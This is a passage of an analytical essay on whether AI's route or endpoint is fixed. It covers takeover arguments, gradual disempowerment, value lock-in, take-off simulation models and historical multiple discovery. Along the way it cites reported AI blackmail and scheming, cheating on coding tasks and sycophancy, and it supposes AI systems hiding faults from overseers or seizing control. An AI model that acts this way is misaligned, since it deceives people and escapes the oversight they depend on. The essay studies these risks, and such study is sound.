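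The last step is like the lottery example, which works because every set of numbers is equally likely to come up. The step would fail if something favoured the rare good outcomes. For instance, a lock with five pins, each set at one of ten heights, has 100,000 possible keys. A random key will almost never open it, but a locksmith's copy of the right key almost always will. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may be bad, but that's no reason to suspect poison.

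Yudkowsky and Soares think training is an unreliable way to give an AI the goals its developers intend, and their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. Adler points out that selection for eating rich food could explain a taste for fat and sugar, but that hardly anyone would have predicted that people would want such food frozen.

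*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that most people still want children, and often insist on having their own. Barnett and colleagues object to the comparison itself. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think AI training is more like bringing up a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest. The child will very probably condemn it too. MIRI grants that AI training is much less random than natural selection, but says training still finds simple substitutes for the intended goal first. The evolutionary comparison gives a reason to worry about unintended goals, but it is a weak basis for near certainty because it rests on one species and a process that both sides agree is different from AI training.

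Today's AI systems provide more direct evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI has alien drives, citing cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the drives look human. Human drives are less reassuring than they suggest, because tyrants have them too. Barnett and colleagues also wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI plotting to kill everyone. That would be weak evidence about a system that could succeed, since a system with no chance of success has little reason to try.

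Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about AI before superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because theories that predict an endpoint usually also predict something about the route. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next week. But the complaint applies to optimists as well. If an optimist and a pessimist expect exactly the same events until superintelligence arrives, no one can tell before then which of them is right.

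### One chance or many

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will not be able to do this with superintelligence. Developers can correct an AI system while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is powerful enough, any attempt to do so would succeed. Any method of controlling it must therefore work the first time it is needed, even though developers could test the method only on weaker systems.

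Barnett and colleagues reply that AI won't go from harmless to all-powerful overnight. They compare the systems in between to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Developers could learn from the failures of such systems, as OpenAI did when it made each version of its language models more controllable than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because they will all turn on their owners once they are fully grown.

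Slow growth helps only if lessons learned from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. If they do, ten years between the first serious failure and the first unstoppable system would be much safer than ten days. Even someone who accepts most of MIRI's argument could therefore think that the speed of take-off affects the outcome.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how the lessons might carry over. Developers start with AI agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months. They tell these agents to build a system that can be trusted with twenty-four-month tasks. The agents can do this by working in teams, or by testing the new system on problems whose answers they already have. That system then builds the next one, and so on, so no system ever has to control one vastly more intelligent than itself.

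This plan depends on how much of its tendency to disobey each generation passes on. Suppose the tendency is multiplied by *k* each generation. After ten generations, it falls to about a tenth of its original size if *k* is 0.8, but grows to about six times its original size if *k* is 1.2. An almost trustworthy system might help to correct its successor, while a less trustworthy one might hide its faults, so *k* could itself depend on how well developers did with the first generation. A small difference at the start would then determine whether AI follows instructions almost perfectly or nobody controls it. This would be equilibrium dependence, because the outcome would depend on the route taken.

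Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because they think any AI capable of solving the problem would already be too intelligent to trust. A commenter on the post adds that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, since Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Another commenter objects that feeling unsure doesn't make a question open. Many people couldn't immediately give the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, but it must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10. A short argument can sometimes settle a question that looked open, but nobody has yet found one that settles the question of AI takeover for most people who have studied it.

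Adler reports that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could learn to control superintelligence with enough time, and that they want people to build it eventually. They propose an international treaty to restrict research until people can do so safely. Their easy call is that extinction follows on almost any route where superintelligence comes before a reliable way to control it. They think extinction could be avoided if control came first.

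### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the account. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI comes to run an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no real part. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and eventually nobody can reverse the change.

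Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. If automation reduces that share to 5 per cent, the same strike would barely affect the budget. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system follows its owner's instructions. Each company replaces workers because its competitors are doing so, and each ministry uses AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

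A sudden takeover and a slow drift could both leave people without control, but the results would differ. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a takeover that kills everyone, whereas after a slow drift people could live for decades in a society they no longer run. If a few owners still command the AI, most people have lost control even though some humans keep it. Describing all three outcomes as a loss of control may make the end seem less dependent on the route, but that description is very coarse, and other routes could lead elsewhere.

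Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He also discusses an account by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which several smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. In both accounts, he argues, each harm makes others worse but nothing counteracts them. He finds this unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and he sees early signs of it in strikes over AI in the creative industries. He expects people whose living depends on the AI industry may come into conflict with those who have lost work or independence to it.

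People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to customers who hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money, causing it to fail. He coins the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies and public debate.

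This is good evidence that the route will be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but weaker evidence that the outcome will differ. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking in nineteenth-century England was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to hold off a revolution.

A toy model shows why timing might decide whether resistance works. Let *s* be the share of work that AI has taken over. Suppose people's anger is proportional to *s*, and their power to disrupt the economy is proportional to the share of work they still do, 1 − *s*. If the force of their resistance is the product of the two, *s*(1 − *s*), it is greatest when AI has taken over half of all work. By the time AI has taken over 90 per cent, the force has fallen by almost two thirds. Real anger and power won't change this neatly, but people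 could plausibly be angriest when they have little power left. Lasting protections won at the halfway point could still matter long after people had lost the ability to strike.

### How early choices could last

MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events this century could have permanent effects on the future, even if humanity survives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine in *AGI and Lock-In* how a set of values could last for an extremely long time after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. If they are right, who or what ends up in control could depend on the route AI development takes, even if how capable AI eventually becomes does not.

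Past rulers couldn't make their aims permanent. They died, their successors had other ideas, and officials misunderstood or ignored their wishes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could overcome these problems. A digital record of somebody's values can remain exact indefinitely, and AI systems that share those values could apply them to new situations. If later versions drifted, others could compare them with the original and replace them.

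Keeping several copies makes this kind of record very durable. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in any year, and that every year the majority corrects the rest. With five copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about one in 100,000. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and a thousand copies could be no safer than one if they all share a hidden flaw.

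An accurate record is useless without the power to enforce it. AI police and soldiers could make a coup much harder, since they wouldn't grow tired of a ruler or sympathise with protesters. MacAskill considers several other changes that could make early choices last. Leaders might live for thousands of years, or people might design their successors to share their values. Defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge whoever already held territory. Technology might also approach its limits, so that no new invention upset the balance of power, as cannon did by knocking down castle walls.

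Decisions with lasting effects may also come very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This could bring new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to claim resources in space. If that century of progress took five years, technology would advance by the equivalent of forty years during a two-year treaty negotiation. The first government or company to act might settle the question before others had agreed on a position.

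Smaller choices can persist without anyone trying to make them permanent. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early decisions about training data and rules that leave traces in later AI models. Some Chinese models, for example, reportedly refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, consistent with the country's content rules. Later systems may inherit this behaviour. But a company that notices inherited behaviour can usually retrain its model, so most imprints probably fall well short of lock-in.

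Values or power may not become locked in, because the plan described in *AGI and Lock-In* needs AI that reliably keeps the goals somebody gives it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will soon know how to build such AI. If they are right, a dictator who used AI to try to make his rule permanent would probably lose control of the AI. Lock-in could still happen, though, because the AI could make its own goals permanent.

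Lock-in also seems to require that no outside rival can overturn it. A ruler may be secure at home and still lose to a stronger country, as with Japan's gunsmiths. A single world government would avoid this problem, as would several governments with defences too strong for any of them to conquer another. People who could lock in their values might also not want to. They might expect to learn more, and write rules that let later generations change course, as many constitutions do. Even without such rules, early differences might fade if people with more time and knowledge tended to reach the same moral views, but nobody knows whether they would.

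All these mechanisms depend on technology that does not yet exist. They make a very long lock-in plausible, especially if one group gains control of advanced AI before anyone else does, but they don't show how likely such a lock-in is. They also don't show which early choices would last, so people might be unable to influence the final outcome even if it depended on those choices.

### Why the route matters even if the end is fixed

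People can suffer badly on the way to an outcome that was probably coming anyway, as happened with India's independence. A war over AI could kill millions of people without changing what AI can eventually do.

In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a way to compare such effects. He draws a curve, *v*(*t*), showing how good humanity's future is at each time *t*. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve until humanity's end, or *V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t*. Two futures can therefore be equally good at the end but have very different total values.

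Whether progress is worth speeding up then depends on what causes humanity's end. Suppose this year is worth 10 units and each later year is worth one unit more, for a hundred years, so the last year is worth 109. Speeding everything up by a year means skipping to the year worth 11. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid nobody can stop, people lose the year worth 10 but gain one worth 110, so the total rises by 100. If the end comes when technology reaches a certain level, they lose the year worth 10 and gain nothing, because the end also comes a year sooner.

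Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with present methods is an end of the second kind. Delaying it by ten years would give eight billion people up to 80 billion more years of life in total, even if the superintelligence killed everyone afterwards. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because they expect humanity to survive and enjoy the benefits.

If early choices can affect how good the final state is, speed matters much less. Suppose humanity reaches a stable state that lasts until a fixed date a million years from now. Arriving a year earlier adds at most one more year of that state. Making the state 1 per cent better adds as much value as ten thousand more years of it. Even that improvement would be worth waiting centuries for, if waiting brought it about.

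## Simulation models of take-off

Whether people would have time to notice and fix mistakes during take-off depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research. Several forecasters have built simulation models to estimate this speed. A simulation model is a set of equations used to calculate how good AI would be in each month from the present onward. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the equations, so forecasters run the model many times. For each run, they draw the numbers at random from ranges they find plausible, and the result is one possible route through take-off.

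A large set of runs shows how much the routes differ. Thousands of runs may take different paths to the same level of ability, but this isn't evidence that the end is fixed if the modeller wrote that level into the equations, because every run would then reach it.

### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The models differ in detail, but most of them share a loop:

1. An AI company has researchers and chips. It uses some chips to train AI systems, some to run experiments, and some to run AI workers.
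2. The AI workers do a share of the research tasks, and the human researchers concentrate on the rest.
3. This labour and the experiments together produce better software, which gets more out of the same chips.
4. Better software and extra chips raise effective compute, so AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and the loop starts again.

Suppose AI does half of the tasks almost instantly. The human researchers then have twice as much time for each remaining task. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, they have ten times as much, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the tasks, the time for each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Going from 98 to 99 per cent therefore doubles that time, as does going from zero to 50 per cent.

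Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop down. Experiments also slow it because they need chips, however cheap the labour is. If a research project takes two weeks of programming and two weeks of waiting for an experiment to run, an AI that programs instantly can only halve the total time. To go faster than that, the company needs more chips, or researchers who can learn as much from fewer experiments.

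### The same ceiling at three speeds

Once AI does all the research, a single equation can describe the loop. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computation compared with today. Then

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *c*·*S*^(*r* − 1)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, and *c* sets how fast efficiency grows at the start. The number *r* is the return to research effort. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of research effort eventually produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency.

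The exponent comes from two opposing effects. With a fixed number of chips, doubling *S* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, who produce 2^*r* times as much improvement per month. But *S* is now twice as large, so the same improvement is half as large relative to *S*. The growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^*r*/2, or 2^(*r* − 1). If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more hardware. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

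Suppose software can double ten times before it reaches a ceiling, and that the first doubling takes three months. The table also gives the times for a ceiling twenty doublings away.

| Return to research, *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 per cent shorter | about 17 months | about 22 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 60 months |
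| 0.8 | 15 per cent longer | about 60 months | about 300 months |

After ten doublings, all three routes end with software 1,024 times as efficient as at the start, but they get there at different speeds. The tenth doubling takes less than a month when *r* is 1.2 and more than ten months when it is 0.8. A government that needed two years to pass a law would be too late in the first case and would have three years to spare in the second.

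The routes share an endpoint only because the example includes a ceiling. Without one, the equation with *r* at 1.2 gives infinite efficiency after about 23 months, which is impossible. A model with *r* above 1 therefore needs a ceiling, and its height has to come from some other source. With *r* at 1 or below, efficiency stays finite but grows forever, so AI eventually reaches any level of ability that depends on efficiency. This is because ideas in the equation get harder to find but never run out.

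### Earlier models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain and when developers would have that much. She assumed that hardware and software would keep improving at steady rates. Tom Davidson's 2023 take-off model instead made both rates depend on research spending and on how much of the research AI could do. He divided the research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 per cent of them to all of them.

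With the settings Davidson chose, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Developers have since added chips and improved algorithms faster than he expected. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The research organisation Epoch AI later built a similar model, GATE, whose middle settings give 2034. Both models base their estimates of the computation needed for AGI on the brain, so they estimate when developers will reach that amount but not whether it is enough. The modellers don't claim that either model accurately describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research.

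Davidson and Houlden later focused on that period, asking how fast AI could improve its own software if the number of chips stayed the same. They based their estimate mainly on how much the computation needed for the same performance has fallen over time, then adjusted it upwards because better software also brings new abilities. They expressed the gains as if the company had hired more researchers to work in parallel.

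The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it is more useful to measure how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments, which it calls research taste. The choice of measure changes the predicted effect of a chip shortage. If a laboratory can run only a hundred experiments a month, another thousand ordinary researchers will mostly wait their turn, but one researcher with much better judgement can learn more from the same hundred experiments.

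### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, has three stages. The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter most at different times.

The opening stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers. The model estimates when this will arrive using the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would need and extend the trend in time horizons to that point. They adjust the trend downwards in case money, chips or electricity run short, and upwards because AI is starting to help with the research.

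They also think each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never produce. This is a reasonable argument that the doublings must speed up at some point, but it doesn't show when, and their date for the automated coder depends heavily on the timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, found that assuming steady doubling, with his other estimates unchanged, delayed the date by five years, to 2034.

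The middle stage runs from the automation of coding to AI that matches the best human researcher's taste. The project calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher, because a company that had one would no longer need human researchers. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a chip shortage slows experiments.

The last stage runs from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and then to the limits of intelligence, where progress levels off. The project defines superintelligence here as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some runs, this AI arrives within months of the superhuman AI researcher. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company doesn't reach superintelligence until it has more chips.

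Whether a take-off fizzles depends mostly on whether research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The AI Futures Project asks what would happen if taste were the only thing improving. With Eli Lifland's middle estimates, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of his runs, each doubling is faster than the last. In 17 per cent, each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, a ratio that was the middle estimate in the model behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 78 months at Lifland's middle estimate and about 10 months at the older one.

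The model adds chips each year and lets coding improve along with taste. In 26 per cent of Lifland's runs, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and in 43 per cent it does so in under three years. His overall estimates are 30 and 60 per cent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. Those contributions would take longer than better software to speed up progress, but a year or two might be enough. He also thinks companies with a vast supply of AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

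In the model, early take-offs tend to be fast. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder) in 2027, 35 per cent have doublings faster than the *AI 2027* model's, about twice the proportion among all runs. This is partly because the forecasters built in a link between fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure they were right. He thinks a late take-off could be extremely fast, because companies would by then have a huge stock of chips for the new AI to use. If so, a delay would give people more time to prepare but less time to react once take-off had begun.

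Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the forecasters say the rest are intuitive guesses. Its structure is uncertain too. The earlier *AI 2027* timelines model treated software as if it never became harder to improve, an assumption the forecasters had not noticed. Correcting this and making other changes moved their forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. They attribute more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

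### A simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa described one with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It took him about fifteen hours to build and write up. He thought the larger model was too sensitive to the assumption about time horizons, which could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, so he left time horizons out. His model has two equations:

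d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v*(log(*CS*) − log *E*))

*L* is human labour, *C* is the amount of computation, and *f* is the share of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computation help, and β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half when effective compute, *CS*, equals *E*. Its steepness is set by *v*.

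Kwa's ranges for α imply a middle value of about 0.21. At 99 per cent automation, human researchers can put a hundred times as much labour into each remaining task, but research goes only about 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21). To go much faster, a company has to add computation. In most of Kwa's runs, growth in computation raises research output more than growth in labour does.

Kwa plotted forty runs, drawing the parameters from his ranges. Most reach 99 per cent automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s. He gives the median date once as late 2032 and once as mid-2032. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times its present level and software at least a thousand times as efficient. He concludes that this would be transformative AI even without superhuman taste or full automation.

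Most of the spread in Kwa's dates comes from two parameters, β and *v*. At the steep end of his range for *v*, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. At the shallow end it takes an increase of more than 200 million-fold. He assumes that software efficiency is now growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing thirteenfold. Without any acceleration, the transition would take under three years at the steep end and seven and a half at the shallow end.

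No company has yet automated most of its research, so nobody has measured the upper part of the curve. Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but he says this probably isn't feasible because AI did so little of the research until 2025. Repeated experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers would help to estimate *v*. Until someone does them, the model's dates rest largely on what he calls educated guesses.

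Kwa thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. His model agrees with the larger AI Futures Model, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be, because he based his on it and took many of his ranges from other forecasters. Forty runs are also too few to reliably show rare outcomes. If one run in fifty had an unusual outcome, a set of forty would miss it about 45 per cent of the time. Each parameter also has a fixed minimum and maximum, so the model can't produce a future in which, for example, the difficulty of improving software rises faster than his upper limit for β allows.

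### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the eleven months after it published the model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder needed to handle tasks that would take a person one year, not three. At four months per doubling, that change of definition alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

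In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift is 2, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest believable figure, the date would be the spring of 2030.

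All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But each forecaster had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his final uplift numbers. The agreement would be better evidence if three groups working independently had each used one method.

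The August version also simulates the training of each new AI system. Better software helps only after a company has trained a system with it, so even an AI with brilliant ideas has to wait to benefit from them. This made very fast take-offs less likely. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some had already been assuming this, while others hadn't thought much about it.

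The largest change came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this at under 4 per cent.

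They then kept only the runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If the runs also have to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development.

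Filtering runs this way is sensible if the model's equations are right and only its parameter values are uncertain. It is less reliable if the equations are wrong, because the surviving runs then produce the right speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the model's failure and reached no firm conclusion. They are therefore predicting the next few years from the least typical runs of a model that gave the present situation a very low probability.

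The new figure is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. An acceleration of 1.3 would be unremarkable, but 3 would be well ahead of almost every forecast.

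Another of METR's findings fits Kwa's equation. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive on average. If human labour really were twelve times as effective, then at Kwa's middle value for α, research would be about 1.7 times as fast. This illustrates how a huge gain in productivity can become a modest gain in progress, but it is a weak test of the equation, because Kwa's full range for α allows anything from 1.3 to 2.4 and people often judge their own productivity poorly.

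Others read the same evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the date dramatically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees most directly, comparing the forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of research tasks AI could do reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If he is right, models that rely on time horizons have been extrapolating from the wrong trend.

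### How high is the ceiling?

These revisions all concerned dates and speeds, and left unchanged the expectation that AI would eventually go far beyond human ability. They couldn't have changed that expectation much, because the models never calculated it. The AI Futures Model assumes that intelligence has limits and that superintelligence lies below them. The project says these limits usually have little effect on when its runs reach superintelligence, which suggests that it set them well above that level.

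The human brain offers some evidence about how far software could improve. A common rough estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a thirty-year-old's brain has done around 10²⁴ operations. If a company needed 10²⁷ operations to train an AI with the same abilities, its software would be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, which leaves room for ten doublings in efficiency. The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, so the true number of doublings could be anywhere from three to seventeen. The estimate also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

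Even if this calculation is right, the best possible software might be far more efficient than a brain, which evolved to be small enough to fit through a birth canal and to run on about twenty watts. Nobody has a good way to work out how efficient software could become.

The ceiling's effect on timing depends on *r*. In the table above, raising the ceiling from ten doublings to twenty adds about five months when *r* is 1.2 and twenty years when *r* is 0.8. So if there is a software intelligence explosion, an error about the ceiling would hardly affect the forecast of when AI reaches it, even though ten more doublings would make AI a thousand times more efficient. If there isn't one, the same error could make the forecast wrong by decades.

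Physics sets a clearer limit on hardware. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation on 16-bit numbers. If each operation must erase a hundred bits, the chip uses more than two million times the minimum energy. Chips that avoided erasing information could in principle go below that minimum.

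The gap is so large that Landauer's limit wouldn't stop a take-off in its early years. We also can't use the limit to predict where AI will level off. It is the least energy needed to erase a bit, and that doesn't determine how clever a system somebody could build from a given number of operations, or whether engineers will ever get near the limit at a reasonable price.

Chips and electricity could run short much sooner. Suppose a company wants its computation to grow 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes until 2029, while newer chips raise computation per watt 1.3-fold a year. Its demand for electricity then doubles every year. A company that started with one gigawatt would need about a thousand after ten years, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Growth would have to slow before then, so Kwa has computation grow more slowly after 2029, from doubling every year in 2030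 to growing 25 per cent a year in 2058. Because he assumes this slowdown, the model can't be used to predict when the shortage will come.

A software intelligence explosion needs no extra chips, so it could happen despite a shortage of them. The most likely obstacle is running enough experiments on the existing chips. Lifland estimates that unlimited coding labour with the same chips would make research between two and about two hundred times as fast. At the low end, AI that programmed perfectly would do little to speed up research unless its research taste also improved. METR found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would face major bottlenecks over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, study finds*. This finding is relevant, but a shortage of chips for experiments might appear only after AI had made labour far more plentiful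 than it is now.

The point at which AI takes over all the research is also partly an assumption. Kwa's curve approaches 100 per cent automation but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding that levels off at 105 per cent by default, so AI reaches full automation at about the level of effective compute where a curve like Kwa's is at 95 per cent. Kwa calls the 105 somewhat arbitrary. His own choice is deliberately cautious but no better supported by data. The same evidence about the present is therefore compatible with forecasts that differ on whether people will always have some of the work left to do.

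The models are therefore much better evidence about routes than about the capability endpoint. They show that plausible assumptions about research can lead to take-offs lasting months or decades, and they identify the measurements that would narrow the range. They don't show that superintelligence is possible, as Kokotajlo acknowledges when he advises people to use a model like his only after considering whether AGI is possible at all. They also don't show that superintelligence can't be stopped, because their dates assume that nobody tries to stop it. The AI Futures Project's newer version can estimate how much a cut in the supply of chips would slow take-off, but it can't predict whether governments would agree to one.

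None of the equations has a variable for who controls AI. The models' closest measure of the control outcome is how much time people would have to correct mistakes. In December 2025, Lifland's overall estimates were a 30 per cent chance of less than a year between the automated coder and superintelligence, and a 40 per cent chance of more than three years.

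## Historical evidence for convergence

No take-off has happened yet, so nobody can compare these models with a real case. Kevin Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result each time. Researchers have looked for the nearest substitutes: inventions that several people made independently, societies that developed apart, and technologies that improved at a steady rate while their designs changed.

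### Inventions made more than once

Multiple discovery occurs when different people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for examples from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

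Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (made independently by more than one person), and that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished, and other people made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Merton's claim is hard to test because scientists usually stop when they learn that a rival has beaten them, so a discovery that two people were about to make can look as if only one person could have made it.

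The invention of the modern process for making aluminium is good but limited evidence for convergence. Aluminium oxide melts at over 2,000 °C, which is too hot for practical production. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each dissolved it in cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000 °C, and passed an electric current through the liquid to separate out the metal. Hall succeeded in February, and Héroult applied for a French patent in April. As Barnett and colleagues point out, neither knew of the other's work, and manufacturers still use the process today.

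Hall and Héroult worked independently, but both could draw on earlier French work on aluminium, which had already used cryolite, and both were working soon after dynamos had made large electric currents affordable. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would almost certainly still have had cheap aluminium within a year or two. But if engineers had developed the dynamo fifty years later, Héroult could not have made up for the delay. Multiple discovery is good evidence that an invention didn't depend on one inventor, but much weaker evidence about whether it depended on earlier events.

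### From lists to rates

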